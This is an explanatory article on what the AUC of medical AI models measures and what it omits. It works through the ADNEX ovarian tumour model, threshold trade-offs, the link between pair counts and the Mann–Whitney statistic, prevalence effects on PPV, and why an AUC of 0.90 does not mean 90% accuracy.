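# The area under the ROC curve in medical AI: what it tells clinicians, what it leaves out, and how journalists explain it

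## Scores, thresholds and the four possible results of a test

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the figure researchers quote most often for medical AI systems that distinguish people who have or will develop a condition from people who do not. It measures how well a model ranks patients. An AUC of 0.90 means there is a 90% chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. AUC does not show what share of patients the model classifies correctly, whether its predicted risks are accurate, or whether anyone's health improves when doctors use it. Calculating AUC starts with counting a test's right and wrong results.

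### From a number to a decision

A binary classifier is a model that sorts people into two groups. Most binary classifiers produce a number for each person, and somebody has to decide how high that number must be to count as a warning.

The tools doctors use to judge whether an ovarian tumour is malignant give different kinds of result. The Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), which dates from 1990, combines a blood marker called CA125, the woman's menopausal status and five ultrasound findings into a score that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Doctors commonly use 200 as the threshold for suspecting cancer. The score is not a percentage risk, but *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020) compared RMI scores with the tumours' final diagnoses and found that a score of 200 corresponded to an average risk of malignancy of 45% to 50%. Another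 tool, the "simple rules", uses ten ultrasound features to classify tumours as benign, malignant or inconclusive, without giving a score.

ADNEX (Assessment of Different NEoplasias in the adneXa) gives a predicted risk as a percentage. The adnexa are the ovaries, the fallopian tubes and the tissue around them. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues introduced the model in 2014 in *Evaluating the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery using the ADNEX model*. It is a regression formula with nine inputs: the woman's age, her CA125 level, the type of hospital and six features of the ultrasound image. Methodologists still count such formulas as predictive AI and judge them by the same measures as neural networks.

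The 2014 paper works through one patient. She is 55, attends a specialist cancer centre and has a slightly raised CA125 level. The scan shows fluid in her abdomen and a mass 120 mm across, with more than ten cyst compartments and a solid part of 20 mm. ADNEX puts her risk of a borderline tumour at 37.4%, of an early cancer at 10.8%, of an advanced cancer at 8.4% and of a cancer that has spread from elsewhere at 11.0%. Together these make a 67.6% risk of malignancy. (ADNEX counts borderline tumours as malignant, which matters for every figure below.)

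To turn a predicted risk into a decision, clinicians set a threshold and flag every patient at or above it. For ADNEX, an international consensus statement recommends 10%, as Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025) note in *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models*. A flagged woman would have more extensive surgery at a cancer centre, and doctors at any other hospital would refer her to one. The threshold is low because overlooking a malignant tumour usually does more harm than operating too extensively on a benign one. Applying the threshold discards information, because a woman with a predicted risk of 67.6% gets the same result as one with a risk of 11%.

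### Four counts from 894 women

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 performance measures, using ADNEX as the running example. The review appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Its data came from the transIOTA study, which recruited 894 women with an ovarian tumour between 2015 and 2019, all of whom were due to have surgery. The tumour was malignant in 434 women and benign in 460. The team also published each woman's predicted risk and outcome, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

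Diagnosis concerns a condition the patient already has, such as one of these tumours, while prognosis concerns what may happen later, such as needing a permanent stoma after bowel cancer surgery. Internal validation tests a model on the population it was developed on, for instance by holding some patients back, while external validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, time or setting. The transIOTA study was an external validation, since the developers had built ADNEX on 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012.

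With the threshold at 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged (risk below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

"Positive" in these names means only that the model flagged the woman. "True" means the result matched her condition. A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. Every measure in the rest of this section is one of these counts, or the sum of two, divided by a total. Most confusion about these measures comes from losing track of which total was used.

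Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 out of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 296 out of 460, or 64%. The model wrongly flagged the remaining 36% of women with benign tumours, a share called the false-positive rate. Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other, because a model that flagged every woman would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

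Sensitivity and specificity are shares of the table's column totals, and a clinician does not know which column a patient belongs to. A woman who has just heard that she is at high risk wants to know how often women with her result turn out to have a malignant tumour. The model's sensitivity of 95% does not directly answer this, because it is the share of malignant tumours that the model flags. She needs a predictive value, which is a share of a row total. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 414 out of 578, or 72%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, 296 out of 316, or 94%. Van Calster and colleagues describe sensitivity and specificity as looking back in time from the outcome, and predictive values as looking forward from the model's result, and they consider predictive values more useful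 in practice.

The 20 women whose malignant tumours the model missed are 5% of all the women with malignant tumours, or about one in 22. They are also 6% of the women whom the model did not flag, so a reassuring result was wrong about one time in 16. These two percentages happen to be close in this study. The gap is slightly larger for the 164 false alarms, which make up 36% of the women with benign tumours but 28% of the women whom the model flagged.

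Even the PPV is an average over all the women who tested positive. The 72% covers women whose predicted risk was barely 10% and women whose predicted risk was close to 100%, so each woman's own predicted risk is more informative than the PPV, if it is accurate.

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model classified correctly at the chosen threshold. Here that is 414 plus 296, or 710 out of 894 (79%). It is the only one of these measures that includes everyone in the total, and it is what most people have in mind when they hear that a test is "79% right". But it does not show which kind of error the model makes. ADNEX made 184 errors in this group, of which 164 were false alarms and 20 were missed tumours. A model with 164 missed tumours and 20 false alarms would have the same accuracy, but gynaecologists would not consider the two models equally good.

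Papers on machine learning often call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". The quantities are the same.

### The part that prevalence plays

Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the condition or will develop it. In the transIOTA data it was 49% (434 of 894), which is very high because doctors had already selected these women for surgery. Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. If malignant tumours are rare in a group, the model has many more people it could flag wrongly than correctly, so false alarms make up a larger share of its positive results. This happens even if the model is just as accurate among people with a malignant tumour and among people without one.

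The 2020 study by Van Calster and colleagues followed 4,905 patients at 17 centres, including those whose doctors chose to watch the tumour instead of removing it. Malignant tumours made up 26% of the cases at specialist cancer centres and 10% at other hospitals. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had an overall sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 85%. If both figures held in each kind of hospital, then among 1,000 women at the cancer centres the model would flag about 237 of the 260 with malignant tumours and 111 of the 740 with benign ones, for a PPV of 68%. Among 1,000 women at the other hospitals, it would flag 91 of the 100 with malignant tumours and 135 of the 900 with benign ones, for a PPV of 40%. The negative predictive value would rise from 96% at the cancer centres to 99% at the other hospitals.

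Sensitivity and specificity, unlike predictive values, do not depend mathematically on prevalence, as textbooks often point out, because each is calculated within a single column. They can still vary between real groups of patients, which seldom differ in prevalence alone. At the same 10% threshold, the specificity of ADNEX was 71% in the validation data of the 2014 paper, 64% in transIOTA and 85% in the 2020 study. A likely reason for the last figure is that many tumours that doctors only watch look plainly benign on a scan, so a model can easily score them below the threshold. Sensitivity and specificity should therefore be reported with the threshold used and a description of the people tested.

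### Moving the threshold

The threshold does not have to be 10%. Lowering it flags more women, which catches more malignant tumours but also raises more false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. In 2014, Van Calster and colleagues reported results at four thresholds for an early version of ADNEX, which they tested on 980 women with malignant tumours and 1,423 with benign ones. The counts in the last two columns are approximate and are calculated from their percentages.

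| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Malignant tumours missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 94.2% | 77.2% | 57 | 324 |
| 10% | 96.5% | 71.3% | 34 | 408 |
| 5% | 98.4% | 59.4% | 16 | 578 |
| 3% | 98.9% | 46.6% | 11 | 760 |

All four rows describe the same model and the same group of women, and only the threshold differs. As the threshold falls, the number of false alarms for each extra tumour found rises steeply. Lowering it from 15% to 10% finds about 23 more malignant tumours and adds 84 false alarms, or roughly four for each extra tumour. From 10% to 5%, there are about nine false alarms for each extra tumour. From 5% to 3%, the model finds only five more tumours, with about 36 false alarms for each. A threshold of zero would miss no tumours but would flag every woman, so the model would be of no use. The ROC curve, from which AUC takes its name, shows this trade-off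 by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

Any test can reach a sensitivity of 99% if its threshold is set low enough, so readers of a press release need the specificity at the same threshold to judge such a figure. Comparing two models by sensitivity can also mislead if their specificities differ. In the 2020 study, RMI at its usual cut-off of 200 found only 60% of malignant tumours against 91% for ADNEX, but its specificity was 95% against 85%, so part of the gap came from the choice of cut-offs. When Van Calster and colleagues compared the models at an equal specificity of 90%, the sensitivities were 70% for RMI and 87% for ADNEX, which left ADNEX still clearly ahead, but by 17 percentage points instead of 31.

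Accuracy also changes with the threshold, and not always in the direction a clinician would want. The predicted risks in the transIOTA data were on average too low, so Van Calster and colleagues adjusted them with a formula that kept the women in the same order. Most risks were now higher, so the 10% threshold flagged more women, as a lower threshold would have done before the adjustment. Missed malignant tumours fell from 20 to 7, and false alarms rose from 164 to 269. Accuracy dropped from 79% to 69% because missed tumours and false alarms count equally towards it. But there were about eight extra false alarms for each extra tumour found (105 for 13), and a clinician who uses a 10% threshold in effect accepts up to nine.

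## What the area under the ROC curve measures

At each threshold, a model has one sensitivity and one false-positive rate, which are the coordinates of one point on its ROC curve. In the 2014 figures for ADNEX, the point for the 10% threshold is 28.7% of the way across the plot (the false-positive rate) and 96.5% of the way up (the sensitivity). The full curve has a point for every threshold that changes which patients are flagged, and seven invented patients are enough to draw a curve by hand.

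### A curve from seven patients

A model scores seven patients for a disease. The three sick patients, who have the disease, score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The four healthy patients, who do not have it, score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

A threshold above 0.9 flags nobody, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both zero and the curve begins in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold to each score in turn flags one more patient each time. Each sick patient flagged adds 1/3 to the sensitivity and moves the curve up, while each healthy patient flagged adds 1/4 to the false-positive rate and moves it right.

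| Threshold | Newly flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Line moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | nobody | 0 | 0 | (start) |
| 0.9 | sick | 1/3 | 0 | up |
| 0.7 | healthy | 1/3 | 1/4 | right |
| 0.6 | sick | 2/3 | 1/4 | up |
| 0.4 | healthy | 2/3 | 1/2 | right |
| 0.3 | sick | 1 | 1/2 | up |
| 0.2 | healthy | 1 | 3/4 | right |
| 0.1 | healthy | 1 | 1 | right |

The result is a staircase that ends in the top right corner. The area beneath it consists of four vertical strips, one for each move to the right. Each strip is a quarter wide. Their heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is ¼ × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1), or 0.75.

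Because the strips are equally wide, 0.75 is also the average of their heights. This is why *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes AUC as the average sensitivity over all possible false-positive rates. The average gives the sensitivity at a 90% false-positive rate the same weight as the sensitivity at 10%, although few clinics would accept a false-positive rate of 90%.

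### Twelve pairs

AUC can also be interpreted without thresholds, as the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient has the higher score. Three sick and four healthy patients make 12 such pairs. The sick patient who scored 0.9 outscores all four healthy patients, the one who scored 0.6 outscores three, and the one who scored 0.3 outscores two. The sick patient scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is again 0.75.

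The two numbers must be equal. The square plot can be divided into 12 equal cells, with one row for each sick patient and one column for each healthy patient, in the order in which the falling threshold flags them. Each cell has an area of 1/12 and stands for one pair. A cell lies under the staircase if the line goes up for that sick patient before it goes right for that healthy one, which happens exactly when the sick patient has the higher score. The area under the staircase is therefore the share of pairs that are ranked correctly.

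With very large groups, the staircase becomes a smooth curve, and *Some proofs on ROC curves* gives the same argument in calculus. If the threshold is set at any healthy person's score, the height of the curve at that point is the share of sick people who score higher. This is also the chance that a random sick person outscores that healthy person. The area is the average of that chance over all healthy people. The proof works for any shape of score distribution, which Hanley and McNeil considered its most important feature in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982).

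Sometimes a sick and a healthy patient have the same score. Such a pair counts as half, as if a coin toss had settled it. The general formula is

AUC = (C + ½T) / (m × n)

where C is the number of correctly ranked pairs, T is the number of tied pairs, and m and n are the numbers of sick and healthy people. If the healthy patient with 0.4 had scored 0.6 instead, one correct pair would have become a tie, and AUC would have been 8.5/12, or 0.71. On the plot, the threshold would have reached a sick and a healthy patient at the same moment, so the line would have climbed diagonally and cut one cell of the grid in half.

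Ties are common when people do the scoring. Hanley and McNeil used one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". With 58 normal and 51 abnormal patients, there are 2,958 pairs. The ratings put 2,487 pairs in the right order and 161 in the wrong order, and tied 310. Counting each tie as half gives (2,487 + 155) / 2,958, an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911, because straight lines between a handful of points cut off a little of the area.

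The top line of the formula is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which is equivalent to the Wilcoxon statistic. Statisticians knew it long before they used it for this purpose, and they use it to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. U can also be calculated without listing the pairs. When all seven patients are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the sick patients hold ranks 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 15. Subtracting 6, the lowest total that three patients could have, leaves 9, the number of correct pairs.

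The shortcut matters for larger studies such as transIOTA, where 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours make 199,640 pairs. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 for ADNEX in these data, so the model ranked roughly 182,000 pairs correctly. The word "discordant" can confuse readers because some papers use it for every pair of one sick and one healthy person, since the two outcomes differ, even if the model ranks the pair correctly. Kowall, Rathmann and Strassburger use it this way in a worked example with two cases and three non-cases, where 5 of the 6 "discordant" pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83.

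### What 1, 0.5 and lower values mean

An AUC of 1 means that every sick person scored higher than every healthy person. Some threshold then separates the two groups perfectly, although it may not be the one chosen. Coin tosses would produce an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a model that cannot tell the groups apart has a curve that follows the plot's diagonal.

AUC can range from 0, which means that every pair is in the wrong order, to 1. Some descriptions, such as the one in *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, give the range as 0.5 to 1, which is the range for useful tests. Values well below 0.5 usually mean that someone has read the scale backwards, for instance by treating high values as a warning when the disease lowers them. Reversing the scores turns an AUC of 0.25 into 0.75.

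A score with an AUC of 0.5 can still be useful, because AUC measures only whether sick people tend to score higher than healthy people. Suppose that very high and very low levels of a blood marker both signal disease. Two sick patients have levels of 9 and 1, and two healthy patients have levels of 5 and 6. The first sick patient scores higher than both healthy patients and the second scores lower than both, so the AUC is 0.5, but anyone looking at the four numbers could separate the groups.

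### How certain the number is

Researchers calculate AUC from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far the result could plausibly be from the AUC they would get with unlimited numbers of similar patients. The AUC of 0.75 from seven patients is close to worthless as an estimate of that value. If the scores were unrelated to the disease, all 35 ways of placing three sick patients among seven ranks would be equally likely. Seven of the 35 give an AUC of 0.75 or more, so such scores would do at least this well one time in five.

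Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.20 for the seven patients. Adding two standard errors to 0.75 gives an upper limit above 1, the largest possible area. Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020), in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, suggest calculating the interval on a transformed scale (the logit), which keeps it below 1. For the seven patients, this gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.96.

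For ADNEX in the transIOTA data, the 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.89 to 0.93. To calculate it, Van Calster and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from the 894 women and measured how much the AUC varied across those samples.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients, and a large total does not help much if one group is small. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a study of 40 sick and 40 healthy people with an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.044. With the same AUC, a study of 10,000 people, only 20 of them sick, has a standard error of about 0.054. A paper that reports thousands of patients should also give the number who had the condition.

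Comparing two models takes even more patients. Hanley and McNeil calculated that detecting a true difference between 0.825 and 0.90 with 80% probability takes 176 sick and 176 healthy people for each model, if each is tested on separate patients. Testing both models on the same patients requires fewer people, but small differences are still hard to establish. Verbakel and colleagues compared two models that predict whether tumour tissue remains after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. In 550 patients the AUCs were 0.77 and 0.80. The interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.08, so it is unclear whether the second model discriminates better.

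A confidence interval reflects only chance variation in which patients entered the study. It doesn't account for differences between those patients and another hospital's, or for errors in the diagnoses that researchers compare the scores with.

### Two overlapping hills

Plot the scores of a large number of sick people as one hill and those of healthy people as another. If the hills lie on top of each other, the score cannot discriminate, and as they move apart AUC rises towards 1. When both hills are normal curves (the familiar bell shape) with the same spread, the distance between them determines AUC exactly:

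AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The formula comes from subtracting a random healthy person's score from a random sick person's score. The difference is d on average. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √2. The sick person has the higher score whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is Φ(d/√2).

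| Distance d | AUC | Overlap of the two hills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 13% |

The overlap is the share of each hill's area that also lies under the other hill. It can be substantial even when the AUC looks impressive. ADNEX's AUC of 0.91, for example, corresponds to hills about 1.9 standard deviations apart, which still overlap by a third.

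The formula also helps explain why a good model is hard to improve. Verbakel and colleagues simulated a marker that was 0.8 standard deviations higher in patients with the condition, and its AUC was 0.71, as in the table. A second marker, equally strong and unrelated to the first, raised AUC to 0.79. By the formula, a third such marker would raise it to only 0.84. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (2012) derives a related expression that links AUC to a predictor's odds ratio and to how much the predictor varies between patients.

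Janssens and Martens (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods: Revisiting the area under the ROC Curve*, argue that the hills are the best way to understand AUC. In their view, a ROC plot is another drawing of the same two hills. To get from one to the other, they first replace each hill with a cumulative curve, which shows the share of the group at or below each predicted risk. They then stretch and squeeze the horizontal axis until the healthy people are evenly spaced along it, which turns the healthy group's cumulative curve into a straight diagonal. Finally, they flip both axes to produce the ROC plot. Its diagonal, which textbooks present as a reference line for a useless model, is the distribution of the healthy group.

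On this reading, the area between the curve and the diagonal measures the separation of the groups. In an earlier preprint, *A more intuitive interpretation of the area under the ROC curve*, Janssens (2017) suggested reading the initials AUC as "area between the curves." The area between the curve and the diagonal equals AUC minus 0.5, which is 0.25 for the seven patients. Doubling it gives Somers' D, the share of pairs in the right order (9/12) minus the share in the wrong order (3/12), which is 0.5 here.

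Janssens and Martens use the picture to answer the common complaint that AUC barely changes when researchers add a substantial risk factor to a good model. They argue that if the curve has not moved, the new factor has not separated the two groups any further, so AUC should not change. They concede that AUC can miss a real improvement from a strong but rare risk factor, because such a factor changes the predictions for only a few people.

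The picture shows that AUC is about separation, but it makes the number only a little more intuitive. Hills of many different shapes share an AUC of 0.75, so the shapes can't be worked out from the number. Stretching the axis also removes the risk scale, so a ROC curve looks the same whether typical risks in the two groups are 1% and 2% or 10% and 90%. Janssens and Martens acknowledge that the exact hills can't be redrawn from the curve alone. In small studies, the curve may not even show their rough shape. In simulations by Verbakel and colleagues, ROC curves from samples of the same population varied enormously with 50 patients and still considerably with 500.

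Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues (2020) replied to Janssens in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 3. The ROC plot* that plots of the risk distributions are more informative than a ROC curve without thresholds, which they called "a waste of space in medical journals". Verbakel and colleagues looked at 86 studies that had externally validated a prediction model. Of these, 52 printed a ROC curve without thresholds, and only one marked several thresholds on the curve. Both sides agree that AUC measures discrimination, and their dispute is about the plot.

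### Two changes that leave AUC the same

AUC depends only on which score in each pair is higher, so it stays the same when the scores change, as long as the patients remain in the same order. For example, squaring the seven patients' scores gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 for the sick patients and 0.49, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 for the healthy ones. Nine of the 12 pairs are still in the right order.

Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing all of ADNEX's predicted risks by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91. But no woman's predicted risk could then exceed 1%, so the usual 10% threshold would flag nobody. A model can therefore have a high AUC even if its predicted risks are badly wrong, that is, poorly calibrated.

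The change must preserve every difference in rank. Turning a score into a yes-or-no result loses some of these differences because everyone on the same side of the threshold gets the same result. The ROC curve of a yes-or-no result has a single corner, and its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold in the transIOTA data, that average is 0.80, compared with 0.91 for the full range of predicted risks. The difference is one measure of how much ranking information is lost by applying the threshold.

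AUC also stays the same when sick people become rarer or more common, as long as the scores within each group keep the same distribution. If we replace each of the four healthy patients with 100 identical copies, prevalence drops from 43% (3 of 7) to 0.7% (3 of 403). The number of pairs rises from 12 to 1,200 and the number in the right order rises from 9 to 900, so AUC is still 0.75. The ROC curve doesn't change either, because neither of the rates it plots depends on prevalence. The formula for the curve in *Model-Based ROC Curve* contains the distribution of predicted risks in each of the two groups and no term for prevalence.

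The PPV, which does depend on prevalence, drops from two in three to two in 102 at a threshold of 0.5.

For this reason some researchers call AUC misleading when a condition is rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because a measure of discrimination is not supposed to reflect how common a condition is or how much harm each kind of error does. Their defence of the measure is fair, but a paper on a rare disease that reports AUC should also report the PPV.

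The condition that the score distributions stay fixed matters in practice. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) explains that when a model predicts future illness, the scores of the sick and healthy groups both come from one distribution of risk in the population. Of 100 people with a true risk of 20%, about 20 will end up in the sick group and 80 in the healthy group. If the population ages and its risks change, prevalence and both groups' score distributions usually change together, and AUC may change with them.

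### When the outcome takes time

Many models predict an event such as death or the return of a cancer. Patients have the event at different times, and some leave the study before researchers know whether they will have it. The concordance index, often called Harrell's C after the biostatistician Frank Harrell, extends pair counting to such data. A pair of patients is usable if researchers know which one had the event first, and it is correct if that patient had the higher predicted risk.

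| Patient | Predicted risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | died after 1 year |
| B | 0.8 | died after 3 years |
| C | 0.3 | left the study alive after 2.5 years |
| D | 0.4 | still alive when the study ended at 5 years |

Four of the six possible pairs are usable. B and C cannot be compared because C may have died before or after B, and C and D cannot be compared because neither death was observed. The model ranks three of the usable pairs correctly and gets A and B wrong, because A died first but had the lower predicted risk. The concordance index is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

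This number does not mean the same as an AUC of 0.75, because it includes pairs in which both people died, such as A and B, and so depends partly on who died sooner, whereas AUC compares only people who had an event with people who did not. To calculate an AUC for these patients, researchers must first fix a time horizon, and the same predictions can give different AUCs at different horizons. At two years only A has died, and A's predicted risk is higher than those of C and D but lower than B's, which gives an AUC of 0.67. At five years A and B have died, D is alive, and C's status is unknown. Leaving C out gives an AUC of 1.

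Leaving C out is also a crude solution. Verbakel and colleagues warn that naive calculations mislead when follow-up is incomplete, because some of the people who left would have had the event later. Some methods allow for this, but their results are harder to interpret. Papers often call both AUC and the concordance index the "c statistic", so readers need to check whether the outcome was a plain yes or no and, if not, what period the figure covers.

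### From radar to radiology

The term "receiver operating characteristic" comes from radar engineering, where the receiver was a piece of equipment. Many accounts, including that of Zou, O'Malley and Mauri (2007), date the method to the Second World War. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), a blog post that reviews the early papers, found no evidence that anyone used ROC curves during the war. British radar operators judged by eye whether a signal on the screen was an aircraft. The earliest uses of the name it identifies are in American technical reports from 1953 by Wesley Peterson, Ted Birdsall and William Fox.

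Peterson and Birdsall worked at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), signal detection theory began in the 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer given a fluctuating voltage should decide whether it is pure noise or contains a signal. Their colleagues soon applied the theory to human hearing and other senses.

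The comparison of pairs comes from psychological experiments. In a "two-alternative forced choice" test, the subject receives two stimuli, one noise and the other noise plus a signal, and must say which contains the signal. The psychologists David Green and John Swets showed in 1966 that the area under the ROC curve equals the share of correct answers in such a test. In *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, Bamber (1975) then connected the area with the Mann–Whitney statistic.

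Lee Lusted brought ROC curves into medicine in a 1971 article about how radiologists' diagnoses vary with the criteria they apply. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper in *Radiology* gave medical researchers the pair interpretation, along with standard errors and sample sizes. In *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (1997), Bradley studied AUC as a way to evaluate machine-learning algorithms.

### Whether it matters that the pair is artificial

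Psychologists' subjects faced pairs, but doctors are not given one sick and one healthy patient and asked which is which. Janssens and Martens list this among the standard reasons for calling AUC clinically irrelevant, and the complaint describes consultations correctly. A gynaecologist sees one woman at a time, does not know her diagnosis and has to choose an operation. AUC gives neither the woman's risk nor the threshold at which more extensive surgery makes sense.

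Even in research, the pairs are usually formed by calculation. Hanley and McNeil explain that when a reader rates images one at a time, the analyst reconstructs the forced choice from the separate ratings. They preferred this to showing the reader actual pairs because it needs fewer images. In their example, about 200 images shown in pairs would have given the same precision as the 109 rated singly.

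The reply to the complaint is that AUC is meant to measure how well the scores separate two groups, and comparing pairs is only one way to describe the result. The same number can be found by comparing each sick patient with the whole healthy group. The three sick patients outscored 100%, 75% and 50% of the healthy ones, an average of 75%. For ADNEX, a woman with a malignant tumour had, on average, a higher predicted risk than 91% of the women with benign tumours. The ranking has a direct practical meaning in a queue. If a hospital used such scores to decide whose scan to read first, a sick patient would wait, on average, behind 9% of the healthy ones.

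Hanley and McNeil deliberately distinguished this separation from medical decisions. A decision also depends on how many patients are sick and how much harm each kind of error does, and the count of pairs reflects neither. Janssens and Martens accept that AUC doesn't account for costs and harms, but they blame the people who misuse it as a measure of usefulness.

That answers the objection to AUC as a measure of discrimination. But AUC does not show how well a model handles difficult patients, because every pair counts equally. A pair made up of an advanced cancer and a simple cyst, which almost any doctor could tell apart, adds as much to AUC as a pair that experts would disagree about.

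## Why an AUC of 0.90 does not mean 90% correct

An AUC of 0.90 means that a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly. Readers and some headline writers misread it to mean that the model classifies 90% of people correctly (accuracy), that it finds 90% of the people with the condition (sensitivity), or that 90% of the people it flags have the condition (PPV). The mistake is hard to notice because all four measures are percentages and a good model may reach 90% on more than one. But each is a percentage of a different total, and a model with an AUC of 0.90 can have a PPV of 7%.

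### Ten thousand people

Suppose a model's scores form two bell curves with the same spread, one for sick people and one for healthy people, and the averages are 1.81 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(1.81/√2), or 0.90. (*Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* (2019) gives the general formula, which also covers curves with different spreads.)

A clinic wants a specificity of 90%, so it puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average for healthy patients. That threshold is 0.53 standard deviations below the average for sick patients. 70% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the sensitivity is 70%.

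The clinic now tests 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. The model finds 70 of the 100 sick people. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy people, producing 990 false alarms. Only 70 of the 1,060 alarms are true, so the PPV is 6.6%, or about one in 15.

The model classifies 70 sick and 8,910 healthy people correctly, so its accuracy is 89.8%. This is close to the AUC of 0.90 only by coincidence. When 99% of people are healthy, accuracy is almost the same as specificity, and the clinic chose a specificity of 90%. Calling everyone healthy would give an accuracy of 99% but would find no cases.

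Other thresholds give very different results for the same model and the same 10,000 people:

| Threshold chosen to give | Cases found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity | 90 | 2,956 | 3% | 70% |
| 90% specificity | 70 | 990 | 7% | 90% |
| the highest accuracy | 5 | 3 | 64% | 99% |
| 90% PPV | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 90% | 99% |

The AUC is 0.90 in every row. Finding 90% of cases is possible, but then 97% of alarms are false. Making 90% of alarms true takes a threshold so high that the model would find about one case in 200. (That last figure depends on the far tails of the bell curves, which real scores seldom follow closely.)

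The third row shows why accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare. Accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms equally, so flagging someone improves it only if that person is more likely to be sick than healthy. At 1% prevalence, hardly anyone scores high enough for that. The most accurate threshold misses 95 of the 100 cases and classifies only about two more people correctly than calling everyone healthy would.

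AUC and accuracy also differ when the disease is common. If half the people were sick, this model's accuracy would be at most 82%, with the threshold midway between the two averages. Reaching 90% would require curves 2.56 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.965. Ranking a sick person above a healthy one is easier than classifying each person correctly. If a sick person scores just below the clinic's threshold, the model misses them, which lowers its accuracy. But that person still outscores almost 90% of healthy people, so almost 90% of the pairs that include them count as correct.

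### The same model where the disease is common

Now suppose the clinic's 10,000 patients come from a specialist ward where half have the disease. The threshold, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model finds 3,500 of the 5,000 sick people and wrongly flags 500 of the 5,000 healthy ones. The PPV rises from 7% to 88%, while accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

Odds make the effect of prevalence easy to calculate. At this threshold, a sick person is seven times as likely to be flagged as a healthy one (70% against 10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of disease by seven. On the ward, odds of 1 to 1 become 7 to 1, a PPV of 88%. In the first group, odds of 1 to 99 become 7 to 99, a PPV of 6.6%. The PPV would be 44% at a prevalence of 10%, and 0.7% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

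Even an excellent model can have a low PPV when the outcome is rare. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that calculated this for suicide. If 20 in 100,000 patients die by suicide, a model with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of only about 2%.

A model with a low PPV can still be useful. In the first group, the clinic could find 70% of the cases by following up 11% of the people. That may be worthwhile if follow-up means a second look at a scan, but much less so if it means an operation.

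### The four figures in real data

ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the transIOTA study, but its accuracy at the 10% risk threshold was 79%. It detected 95% of malignant tumours, and 72% of its positive results were correct. A reader who mistook the AUC for accuracy would expect about 80 errors among the 894 women, but the model made 184. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted the predicted risks, accuracy fell to 69% but the AUC stayed at 0.91.

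About half the ovarian tumours in that study were malignant. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a rare outcome that are close to those of the invented clinic. Its simulations were based on the records of about 3 million mental health patients, 0.92% of whom attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit. A logistic regression model trained on a million records had an AUC of 0.855. When it flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risks, its specificity was 90.5%, its sensitivity 61% and its PPV 5.6%. Its accuracy was 90%, compared with 99% for predicting that nobody would attempt suicide.

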